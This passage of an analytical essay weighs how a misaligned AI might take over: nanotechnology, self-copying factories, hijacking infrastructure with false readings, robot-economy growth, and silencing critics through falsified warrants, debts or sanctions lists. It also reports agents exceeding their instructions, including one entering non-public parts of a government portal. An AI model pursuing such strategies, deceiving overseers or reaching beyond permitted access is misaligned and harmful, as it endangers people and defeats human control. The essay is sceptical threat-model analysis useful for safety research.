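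On bare silicon, the same tool was far less reliable. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that it deposited its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. They then made a version with shorter legs and with carbon in place of the germanium. This version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts and never deposited carbon.

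These results partly support both men. Pushing molecules together often produces the wrong reaction, as Smalley said, but changing the site or the molecule can correct it, as Drexler said. So far, very few reactions are known to work reliably.

The experiments are also a long way from building a machine. One of the best-known designs in the style of *Nanosystems* is a gear of about 3,500 atoms. Building it two atoms at a time would take about 1,750 steps, and each would have to succeed 99.96% of the time to give an even chance of finishing without a mistake. At 97%, even a 100-step run would avoid mistakes only about once in 20 tries. Correcting mistakes would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues did remove some stray silicon atoms. But they worked in a vacuum at very low temperatures, one operation at a time, as did Cowie and colleagues. Nobody has yet shown that such assembly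 can run in parallel, let alone copy itself.

### The route through proteins

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with proteins, where progress has been much faster. In 2008 he considered predicting protein structure the hardest or least likely step, and some people doubted that even a superintelligence could do it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the structures of most natural proteins with good accuracy, and researchers now use AI to design new proteins.

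*A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* points out that protein folding in general remains computationally intractable. Natural proteins fold dependably because evolution kept the ones that did. This is a fair objection to the claim that folding is easy, but it only slightly weakens the nanotechnology scenario, because a designer can also choose sequences that fold predictably.

Drexler, too, has become more hopeful about proteins. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he argues that deep learning has opened a path from protein engineering to molecular machinery, but says his wider argument about AI does not depend on it.

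The difficult step now is getting from soft machines to hard ones. Proteins are flexible, and heat keeps them moving. Drexler has proposed a kind of three-dimensional printer made of biological molecules, but he told GiveWell that it would be accurate only to about a nanometre, ten times coarser than his mature factory. The physicist Richard Jones, whom GiveWell also interviewed, doubted that anyone could develop hard systems from soft ones at all. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that proteins already direct the growth of bone and wood, and that they could in principle form tiny devices that move individual atoms. Bone and wood show that proteins can help make materials very different from themselves, but not that proteins can put each atom in a chosen place.

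Harder materials are also not necessarily better. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* points out that there are several kinds of strength, and that a large diamond crystal withstands impact less well than some materials made of proteins.

### Could an AI design it without trial and error?

A superintelligence might reason its way around all these difficulties, which have arisen for human researchers. The main objection, presented in *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, is that an AI cannot deduce facts that its data do not determine, however intelligent it is. Nobody has studied the parts of a self-copying molecular machine, so somebody would have to run experiments in good laboratories, build prototypes and find out why they failed.

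In reply to several objections, the post argues that engineers can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time only because they already know exactly how each chip behaves. It adds that physicists know the relevant laws but cannot solve the equations exactly for large systems. An AI could start from living cells, but it would then have to find out how to make them communicate and run software. It could not easily disguise this work as unrelated experiments, because those would not give it the data it needed. In *For FAI*, a 2013 post, a materials researcher also described how quickly the equations become harder as particles are added. That post also complained that nanotechnology harms the credibility of AI risk.

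Yudkowsky replied that the same kind of argument would have ruled out AlphaFold. This is a good reason to distrust intuitions about what is too hard to compute, but AlphaFold learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent decades determining, and there is no comparable collection for diamond machinery. Drexler, quoted by one reader of the post, gives a better reply, which is that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses in them. Designers can allow for what they don't know by making parts stronger than necessary and choosing arrangements whose behaviour is easy to predict.

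The silicon experiments give some idea of how much experimentation calculation can replace. Blue and colleagues calculated the strengths of two bonds that compete when their germanium tool pulls away as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts. The difference of 0.03 electronvolts was too small to predict the outcome, so they had to test it. Replacing the germanium with carbon raised the strength of the tool's own bond to 5.488 electronvolts, which widened the margin to about 0.3. They expected the new tool to favour removing silicon, and it did so every time. An AI could therefore avoid many experiments by looking for designs with wide margins, though it would still need some to check its calculations.

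The main disagreement is over how long the remaining experiments would take. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times faster than a person, and that the testing would not take very long. Suppose titotal's 60 years consisted of 54 years of thinking and six years of laboratory work. Instant thought would still leave the six years. Ten laboratories working in parallel might reduce that to seven months, but only if most experiments did not have to wait for the results of others. Ten laboratories would also make the project harder to hide, and concealment was one of Turchin's reasons for wanting nanotechnology.

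### How fast could self-copying machines spread?

If someone did build a machine that could copy itself, repeated doubling seems to give the AI an advantage. The Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square metres and a bus covers about 30, so covering the planet would take about 17 trillion bus-sized units, or roughly 2^44. Starting from one unit, that takes 44 doublings, or 44 weeks if the number doubles every week.

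This calculation leaves out energy. Suppose each unit weighs 12 tonnes and takes 20 gigajoules per tonne to make, about what it takes to make steel from ore. One copy then needs 240 gigajoules. After 26 weeks there would be 67 million units, covering an area the size of Mauritius. Doubling them again within a week would take more energy than humanity now uses in a week. The final doubling would need about 30 times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

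Sunlight alone would be far too slow. With 20% efficient solar panels, a unit that collects only the light falling on its own roof would take about seven years to gather the energy for one copy, so the last 18 doublings would take more than a century. The units could speed this up by first spreading out thin solar panels, or by using nuclear power, but they would still have to get rid of heat. The final week would release nearly 7,000 watts for every square metre of the Earth, which now absorbs about 240 from the Sun. To radiate that away, the surface would have to reach about 320 °C, unless the units could pump most of the heat into the deep ocean.

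Raw materials would also slow them down. The units would weigh about 200 trillion tonnes in total, roughly 100,000 years of steel production at today's rate. The Earth's crust contains enough iron, but extracting it from average rock would mean digging about three metres deep everywhere, including the sea floor. So covering the planet in 44 weeks is not realistic. But an AI wouldn't have to cover the planet to win, and 67 million self-copying factories after half a year would already be an enormous industrial force.

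Much smaller machines escape most of these limits. The sunlight a machine receives depends on its area, while the energy needed to copy it depends on its volume. A bus contains about 400 kilograms of material for each square metre it covers, while a layer of diamond one micrometre thick contains 3.5 grams. Even if copying took 100 megajoules per kilogram, five times the figure assumed for the bus, sunlight could supply the energy for a copy in under three hours. The lowest 16 metres of air contain enough carbon for such a layer. Starting from one machine a micrometre across, covering the Earth would take about 89 doublings, or less than four days at one doubling an hour.

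Yudkowsky and Soares cite a similar estimate by Freitas, in which such machines block out the sky in less than three days. They call it a middling estimate and think the physical limit could be anywhere from three hours to thirty days. Such estimates leave out the limits on growth that real algae face. Many strains double in 10 to 20 hours, and one doubles in just over two hours, but algae have not covered the planet because they run short of nutrients, shade each other and get eaten. A machine made of diamond might be harder to eat, but it would still need a supply of every element in its design, and it would have to work in rain, dust and darkness.

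### Nanotechnology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky's general answer to doubts about nanotechnology, given in *AGI Ruin*, is that his scenario is a "lower-bound model" of what a powerful intelligence could do. If a human can think of a strategy that would work, a much more intelligent planner should find one that works at least as well. On this view, finding a fault in the scenario shows only that the AI would do something else.

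But nanotechnology sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do only if it can be built quickly. If it can't, Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation that such a system would find "some technology at least as powerful as nanotech" is a guess based on the history of technology, in which people have often found some way to do what physics allows. It may be a good guess, but it needs other evidence to support it.

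Biology gives a firmer lower bound on what microscopic machines can do, because living things already exist. Even titotal, who gives self-copying diamond machinery a chance of 10% at most, is over 95% confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible, without knowing how much more impressive. Living things show that microscopic machines can multiply, spread and kill people, but not that they could make computer chips or run a data centre, which an AI would need done once there were no people to do it. The lower-bound defence therefore supports the claim that an AI could defeat human opposition more strongly than it supports the claim that an AI could survive without human labour.

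Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology could win the conflict immediately. This argument depends on what an AI could do with existing machines, networks and people, not on whether molecular machines are feasible.

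## Whether automated machines and networks could take its place

An AI without molecular machines would have to use machines people have already built, or that it could get them to build. It might use these machines to overcome human opposition, or to replace the workers who keep its computers running. Most scenarios in which an AI seizes machines describe how it would overcome opposition, but not who would repair anything afterwards.

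One of these, the 2010 essay *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, supposes that self-improvement reaches some limit of hardware or software while the AI is still far from all-powerful. Its example is a supercomputer that performs 10^20 operations a second and improves to 10^25 before it stops. (The fastest computer of 2010 performed a few times 10^15, and the essay warns that its figures are probably wrong by many orders of magnitude.) This improvement might let the AI take over every device that can receive a transmission, including cars, satellites and the factories of rich countries. The essay adds that by about 2020 the list might also include homes, medical prostheses, robotic soldiers and credit cards.

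The essay also gives a reason why one such AI might get far ahead of its rivals. Getting smarter helps it gain computers, which make it smarter still, so it grows faster the bigger it is. The first to reach a given size would probably keep its lead, even if it was "nowhere near smart enough" to build self-copying nanomachines.

All this depends on poor computer security. The author admits not understanding encryption well, and concedes that a plausible amount of spending might keep individual computers under human control. The essay also ignores maintenance, although a stolen car stops when its battery runs out. Stolen credit cards are limited too, because they can buy only what someone is willing to deliver.

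*Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a 2023 post, describes an AI that gets people to build the machines for it. The title refers to the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while giving the technicians false information. In the post's scenario, an AI company depends on an AI adviser that its staff don't really understand. The adviser gains influence over the systems at rival laboratories, by subverting them or making a deal with them, and then gives all the companies useful advances. It persuades one of them to build general-purpose robots. Within a few years the US, China and Russia all rely on robots for their industry and armed forces, perhaps because the AI has engineered a war that puts any country that automates slowly at a disadvantage. By then people can follow events only with help from AI systems, which show them whatever the AI wants them to see.

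The author expects humanity's defeat to be boring. Spanish soldiers conquered the Aztecs with guns, steel and some resistance to disease. People have killed 80% of all chimpanzees in about a century without trying to, even though killing them is illegal. The author thinks the hard part is automating the economy, because an AI that killed everyone before then would inherit an economy that could not run without people.

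An AI could have three kinds of power over a grid, a factory or a fleet of cars. It could stop the system from working, direct it while people maintain it, or keep it running without people. Stopping such systems can weaken an opponent, and directing them might be enough to rule a country, but an AI that meant to do without humans would have to keep everything it depended on running by itself.

### Disrupting systems that people depend on

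A small fault in a widely used system can stop a lot of activity. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes several examples from November. On the 11th, Microsoft's email and office software failed around the world. The company later traced the failure to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. Two days later, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. A software bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase then delayed customers' payments, an update at Apple interrupted its App Store, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified information during routine maintenance.

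The US government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between these outages, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. But AI contributed indirectly to at least one of them. AI tools had recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patching those flaws.

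Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages more frightening because nobody had attacked. If ordinary mistakes can ground a country's aircraft, a capable attacker could presumably do worse. But aircraft were flying again within hours, and an AI that used disruption as a weapon would have to cause faults faster than people could fix them.

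An AI would also have to spare the systems it relied on. One reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, who lives in China, points out that daily life there depends so heavily on the internet that a few weeks without it would do significant harm. Another suggests that an AI could make society collapse without killer robots, by sabotaging food production and transport. But this would starve the people who run the AI's power stations and cut off its supply of spare parts. Disruption could therefore hurt people badly, or serve as a threat, but it would not give an AI lasting control.

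### Directing systems while people maintain them

To direct a system, an AI needs lasting access to it, a good understanding of how it works, and some way to stop the owners from taking back control. False readings might stop the owners, but only while nobody compares the readings with the machinery. At Natanz, the technicians had false information, but people could still see that centrifuges had broken. Similarly, if a power station stopped supplying electricity, its customers would lose power whatever output it reported.

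The AI in *Stuxnet, not Skynet* must control the screens, and people must also have stopped visiting the factories and counting the goods, or rely on AI for those checks too. This could happen in an economy where robots do most of the work, but only at a late stage of automation. One reader objects that events would never get that far if people kept control of dangerous equipment, such as robot factories and armed drones, or used other AI systems to stop a hostile one. The post argues that other AI systems might collude, but its only reason to think people would give up control of the equipment is the pressure of commercial and military competition.

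AI agents already get into systems that nobody meant them to enter. In September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of agents exceeding their instructions, the first under a new disclosure framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in one case an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

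In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching the cost of healthcare got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It entered parts of the portal that the government says were not public, and opened both public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). The portal exists to let anyone download figures about health programmes, so much of what it holds is harmless.

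OpenAI and the Australian government disagree about what else happened. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the agent reached aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, says it also wrote files to an internal server, but investigators had not confirmed this by late September. Neither side has found evidence that it reached patients' records. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious about OpenAI's delay in telling them. The emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were delays inside the government as well.

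None of these agents took over a factory or a power station, and the one in Australia seems to have been looking for data for its task. The cases are good evidence that agents can get access they shouldn't have, and that the people responsible can take months to find out. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could keep control of an important system once its owners noticed.

### Keeping systems running without people

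The most urgent problem for an AI without human workers would be electricity. People deliver fuel to power stations, balance supply and demand when equipment fails, and repair lines after storms. Without them, most grids would probably fail within days, and a data centre's backup generators would soon run out of diesel. Solar panels and wind turbines need no fuel, but they break, and so do the transformers, cables and cooling pumps that the data centre would still need.

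Every spare part also comes from a factory that has suppliers of its own. If a robot needs a new motor, machines have to mine the ore, refine the copper and wind the wire. An AI wouldn't have to reproduce all of today's economy. One reader of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* points out that it could ignore food, films and medicine and concentrate on computers, transport, mining and weapons. But it would still need chip production, which may be the hardest industry to run.

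In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, asks how long it would take to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished and left behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks it might take decades, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge anyway, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could rediscover it by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. An AI that started experimenting only after everyone was dead would have a shrinking stock of working chips to run on.

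For similar reasons, Yudkowsky does not accept a pandemic as a replacement for nanotechnology in his argument. An AI needs its own manufacturing before it can kill the people who keep its computers running and still survive. He thinks machinery derived from algae could provide this manufacturing. He doubts that a moderately intelligent system could rebuild a collapsed economy with today's robots, but he expects a superintelligence could. So on his view, a sufficiently intelligent AI could survive without nanotechnology. He includes nanotechnology in his scenario because he thinks it would be faster and easier.

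An AI could also keep some people alive to work for it, so it matters how many it would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the labour of tens of millions of people. If robots reduced that number to a few thousand, she thinks an AI might manage with a small group who had joined it willingly or under threat. Lee doubts that the number could fall so far before robots could do everything. Even if machines did 99% of the work in a mine, a forest or a crawl space full of cables, someone would have to be there for the rest, and these places are scattered all over the world. He thinks that even if AI made every important decision and gave people instructions through earpieces, it would still need tens of millions of workers.

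Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to do without people altogether within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They disagree mainly about why today's humanoid robots, which companies make in the thousands or tens of thousands, are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is their control software, as it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI would quickly make the existing robots more useful.

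Lee thinks robots' bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and repairs its own cuts, whereas a robot may need a new motor after a week. He also distrusts extrapolating from promising prototypes. Six years earlier, he had visited a company whose delivery robots already worked well on pavements, and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

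Google DeepMind has shown robots coping with slight disturbances in their surroundings. Cotra expects this technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years, and would expect robots to take longer to replace people if it made no progress at all. But a robot that works alone has to be extremely reliable. One that handled a part every 30 seconds and succeeded 99% of the time would still fail about once an hour. This wouldn't be a great problem in an ordinary factory, where someone can pick up the part. In a factory without people, robots would have to notice and correct every failure, including those of the repair robots.

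### Rebuilding industry from salvage

An AI that lost its human workers might not immediately need a complete industry if it could run on the equipment they left behind. People have debated an extreme case online. Suppose everyone on Earth suddenly died, leaving an AI as capable as John von Neumann on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots under its control. The robots collect more chips and panels from nearby houses, and later from data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and chips can last for decades if kept cool and free of dust, so the AI would have a long time to learn how to make replacements.

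Those who think this would work add that the AI could build a much simpler chip industry than ours. Manufacturers now choose the methods that make chips most cheaply in huge numbers. Machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons are far too slow for that, but they are much easier to build than the most advanced equipment in today's factories. An AI with no competitors could accept slower production and fill square kilometres with these machines.

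A sceptic replied that power stations would fail within weeks, that the robots would wear out with no supply chain to replace them, and that AIs might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots. The sceptic had assumed that the AI depended on the grid. When it became clear that the AI had its own solar panels, the sceptic accepted that it could rebuild industry, though painfully and slowly.

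That concession may have been too generous, because the scenario also assumes that a very capable AI can run on one chip. Today's data-centre chips use about 700 watts each, and a household solar panel produces about 80 watts averaged over day and night, so each chip would need about nine panels and some batteries. Today's leading models need many such chips at once. If each robot needed 10,000 chips, 300 million salvaged chips could operate only 30,000 robots. Software may well become efficient enough to remove this difficulty, but the result would then depend on how much it improves before the humans disappear.

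Robots also wear out, so their population grows only if each one builds more than one successor on average. If a robot lasts 12 months and takes nine months of one robot's work to build, it can leave 1.3 successors, and the population grows. If it lasts only six months, it leaves 0.7, and the population dies out. Robots built from car parts would probably be less reliable than the originals, so the number of successors per robot could fall with each generation. Starting with 1,000 robots instead of two would give the AI more room for accidents, but the population would still eventually die out if robots failed to replace themselves.

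Nobody knows how many successors each such robot would leave. If the number is above one, an AI could survive without either nanotechnology or a working economy. But an AI that cared about its survival would have little reason to take that risk, since if it waited it could have many more robots and a much better idea of how to run a chip factory.

### Robots that build robots

If an AI did wait, ordinary investment might provide what it needed. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a Forethought research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect physical production to accelerate in three stages once AI can do most intellectual work.

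At first, AI directs human workers. It watches them through cameras and phones, advises them as they work, and reorganises their factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. The number of people doing manual work might also double as AI took over office jobs. Together, these changes would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whose interview Rodriguez summarises, describes a similar arrangement, in which superintelligent systems coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone.

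In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A network of mines, factories and machines can make all of its own parts, so it can double in size without human labour even if no single robot can copy itself. Nanotechnology comes last, when factories can't build large objects any faster and designers turn to smaller machines, which can copy themselves more quickly. This reverses the order in Yudkowsky's scenario, where an AI uses molecular machines to avoid needing factories. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might develop nanotechnology early, which would make everything faster.

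They estimate in two ways how long the robots would initially take to double in number. One uses American manufacturing as a whole, which produces about 48 cents of value a year for every dollar of buildings and equipment. If all that value were new equipment, the stock would double in about two years. This leaves out the cost of human labour, but they think running the factories day and night would more than make up for it. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

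The other estimate compares what a robot costs with what it could earn. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and twice as productively would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and a new factory takes one or two years to build. After adjusting for these factors, and for some savings from replacing human engineers and managers, the estimate is again about a year.

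Davidson and Hadshar say they are not very confident in these methods, and one line of their appendix gives the first doubling time as "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong. A first doubling in one year would therefore be fast, but not vastly faster than anything industry has done before.

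Later doublings would probably be quicker, since most products get cheaper as people make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If robots improved at the same rate as the whole economy, the growth rate would double after three doublings. Eventually a doubling might take days or weeks. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks, and some insects do so much faster. But one kind of machine that was slow to improve could hold back all the others, and chip-making equipment is an obvious candidate.

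How long it takes to grow a thousandfold depends heavily on the doubling time. It takes about ten doublings, because 2^10 is 1,024, which means ten years at one doubling a year or ten months at one a month. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the ten doublings take 12, 12, 12, 6, 6, 6, 3, 3, 3 and 1.5 months, or nearly five and a half years in total. The same growth takes two years with the fastest learning in Davidson and Hadshar's range, and seven and a half with the slowest.

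The number of humanoid robots would need to grow roughly a thousandfold. By 2025 people had made fewer than 100,000, and Lee thinks replacing human workers would take 100 million to a billion. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first adequate prototype to that number, which is not much slower than one doubling a year. So Lee and Forethought don't disagree much about how fast factories could multiply. Most of Lee's 50 years is the wait for an adequate prototype, whereas Forethought's estimate starts once AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

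Turchin describes how an AI might use this kind of growth to take over in a world where molecular nanotechnology and extreme superintelligence are impossible. The AI gains power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a politician or through a staged coup, and rules through human puppets. There it builds robots that build more robots, including humanoid ones to operate machinery designed for people. Once the robots can run everything the AI needs, it attacks the rest of humanity with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and drones. Turchin expects chip factories to be the main difficulty.

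But Turchin also thinks the robot economy would have to grow to about the size of the whole world's economy, and his estimate of about a year seems too short. If the country started with a tenth of the world's industry, all of it already automated, it would need 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. At Forethought's initial pace, that would take more than three years, during which other countries could notice the mines, the power stations and the imports of equipment. Turchin proposes building underground for secrecy, but that would rule out solar power. The AI might manage with a smaller economy if it only had to supply its own computers and robots, but it would then have less to fight with if somebody found out.

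A delay in noticing would matter much less if the robots multiplied slowly. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent entered the Medicare portal. In that time, a robot population that doubled every year would grow by 17%, while one that doubled every month would become nearly seven times as large. At the slower pace, an AI would need people to spend years, rather than a few months, overlooking or welcoming what it was building.

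## Legal, financial, reputational and medical pressure on opponents

In an online discussion of how an AI might take over a country, one participant argued that it wouldn't need robots to deal with its opponents, because police officers would arrest them. The participant said that police already arrest people when a computer check shows an outstanding warrant, and that most people with jobs do what they are told.

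An AI that needed years to build up its robots would have a use for such help, since anyone who raised the alarm in that time might stop it. The argument that it could silence these people has five premises:

1. Only a limited number of people could organise effective opposition.
2. Their liberty, money, standing and health depend on automated records and decisions.
3. Officials usually act on those records and decisions without checking them.
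4. An AI could alter the records or steer the decisions.
5. The victims could not get redress in time.

The argument depends on all five, and the evidence for them is uneven. Many cases show officials relying on faulty computers and victims waiting years for redress, but far fewer indicate whether an AI could arrange such harm to a person it chose. The number of people it would have to stop is largely a guess.

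### Arrests on false information

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Herring v. United States* (2009) describes an arrest based on an outdated warrant record. In July 2004, an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, checked for a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring. Coffee County had none, but the computer in neighbouring Dale County listed one, so officers followed Herring and arrested him. They found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in his vehicle. Meanwhile, the Dale County clerk went to get the paper warrant to fax over, but it wasn't there. A court clerk told her that the court had recalled it five months earlier. She reported the error at once, but officers had already arrested Herring. The whole episode took 10 to 15 minutes.

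The officers acted on the database immediately, as predicted in the forum remark. But the error was discovered within 15 minutes because someone had asked for a paper copy. If an AI had invented the warrant, the same request would probably have exposed it.

Herring still lost. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use the drugs and the gun, because the mistake was isolated negligence. The majority said it would have excluded them if the police had run their warrant system recklessly or had knowingly made false entries. The opinion does not consider false entries by an outsider, and excluding evidence does not help an innocent person who was carrying none. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, thought that innocent people would suffer most from careless databases, and that most victims of unlawful searches could not win damages. The Los Angeles Times' *Justices Expand Exclusionary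 Rule Exception* describes an earlier case, in which Phoenix police relied on a quashed warrant that was still in their computer. Ginsburg and John Paul Stevens warned in that case of "the potential for Orwellian mischief."

North Carolina began moving its courts from paper to eCourts, a $100 million digital system, in February 2023. *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems* (Hewlett, 2026) reports that Raleigh officers arrested Kevin Spruill three times that year. Spruill says all three arrests were for a single warrant that officers had already served but that still appeared in the system. Each time, he needed hours to convince the officers that the system was wrong, and convincing them evidently did not correct the record for the next group of officers.

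Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the people who sued over eCourts blamed both software and human errors. The vendor, Tyler Technologies, said their claims had no merit and settled without admitting wrongdoing. According to The Assembly, people elsewhere had made similar complaints about the company's software. In 2016, public defenders in Alameda County, California, found dozens of cases in which police had wrongly arrested people, jails had held people who should have been free, or officials had wrongly told people to register as sex offenders.

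In court, North Carolina's lawyers answered that paper filing had also "provided multiple opportunities for error". They added that most complaints concerned arrest orders that had appeared valid in the system, as Carolina Journal's *Judge allows eCourts lawsuit to proceed against vendor, Mecklenburg sheriff* reports. That defence also supports the argument about AI. An officer who acts on a valid-looking order has usually done nothing wrong, so neither the officer nor the department has much reason to behave differently next time.

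Police can also get a real warrant for the wrong person. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union, list 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software misidentified them. One of them, Kimberlee Williams, lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but spent six months in jail over bank frauds there. Someone on a mailing list for investigators had run an image from a bank's security camera through the software and sent back her name. Detectives compared the photographs, thought the women looked similar, and did not check where Williams had been. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, also spent nearly six months in jail, for a fraud in North Dakota. Bank records showed she had been more than 1,200 miles away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*.

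Fourteen known cases in several years is a small number for a country of that size, though there may be other, unpublicised ones. The safeguards' limited effect matters more for the argument. Police departments' policies often say that a software match is not enough for an arrest, and a detective did look at the photographs in Williams's case, but the detective already knew what the software had suggested. *The Coming AI Hackers* (Schneier, 2021) describes an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a robot guided people badly through a building before the researchers simulated an emergency. All 26 participants then followed the robot, and most did so even when it pointed to a dark room with no clear exit. People have little time to think in an emergency, so the experiment may exaggerate how much officials defer to machines, although the Maryland detectives were not under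 that time pressure.

In all these cases the cause was a mistake by software, by people or by both. No AI chose the victims.

### The Horizon prosecutions

The largest documented case of legal harm through a computer system began in 1999, when the British Post Office started introducing Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in its branches. The software sometimes showed losses that had never happened. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew this before the system went into use, and that some people at the Post Office knew or should have known. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted people who ran its branches in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting, and it demanded that thousands of others repay money that had never been missing. Other authorities brought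 similar prosecutions in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry put the number of people prosecuted and convicted across the UK at about 1,000, according to The Independent.

English law made these prosecutions easier. A 1984 statute required prosecutors who relied on a computer's output to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it did not. But someone running a village post office had no practical way to examine Fujitsu's code, and the prosecutor was the organisation best placed to find the faults. In January 2025 the government asked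 whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It was still in force some months later, when Solicitors Journal also reported that a fault in the courts' own software had made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

People caused the convictions that followed from the software's false losses. This partly supports the argument about AI. If an institution has staked its reputation on a computer system, an AI that corrupted the system might not have to deceive the institution for long, because managers and lawyers would defend the false figures for their own reasons.

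In another respect, Horizon is a poor model for silencing opponents. Its errors fell on whoever was running an affected branch. Most victims had no quarrel with the Post Office until it accused them, and many then became determined opponents. They complained almost from the start, formed an alliance in 2009, won the support of members of Parliament, and took the Post Office to court with about 555 claimants. The judge accepted their main contentions. If an AI falsely accused a dozen critics, they would likewise have a strong reason to find out where the accusations came from.

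### Debts and bank accounts

People need working accounts to pay rent, hire lawyers or run a campaign, and institutions use software to decide much about who has access to money. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to find welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits. After averaging, this person would seem to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits, despite reporting no income.

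The Robodebt software worked as its designers intended, but the policy behind it was unlawful. According to Mortgage Business, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or about A$4,300 each. The government kept the scheme going for three years after heavy criticism began in 2016, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. An anti-corruption commission later found that two of the six people the royal commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, as ministers acknowledged in a *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*.

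Robodebt shows that a government can keep sending false demands long after people have explained what is wrong with them. But the victims were mostly people with little money or influence, and a debt of A$4,300 would not stop a minister or the head of a large company from opposing an AI.

Sanctions on International Criminal Court officials come closer to targeted pressure. In 2025 the US government sanctioned several of the court's judges and prosecutors because it objected to investigations of American and Israeli conduct. American companies may not do business with people on the sanctions list, and many foreign banks avoid them too. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, told *Le Monde* that American companies had closed his accounts, that most of his bank cards had stopped working, and that a travel website had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

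These sanctions were human policy, and the government chose its targets by name. The case shows that someone living thousands of miles from Washington can lose access to much of the modern financial system by being put on a list. But the government acted openly and with legal authority, and an AI would not have that authority unless it controlled or influenced the officials who write the list. If an AI secretly added a name to one bank's copy, the bank could detect the change by comparing its copy with the published version. The sanctions made Guillou's life much harder, but he remained a judge.

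### Reputation

Accusations can also make people ignore a critic. In the forum discussion, a participant predicted that society would label anyone who challenged AI-run companies as a conspiracy theorist and isolate them. Because no single database holds a person's reputation, it is harder to destroy by altering a record, but also harder to repair.

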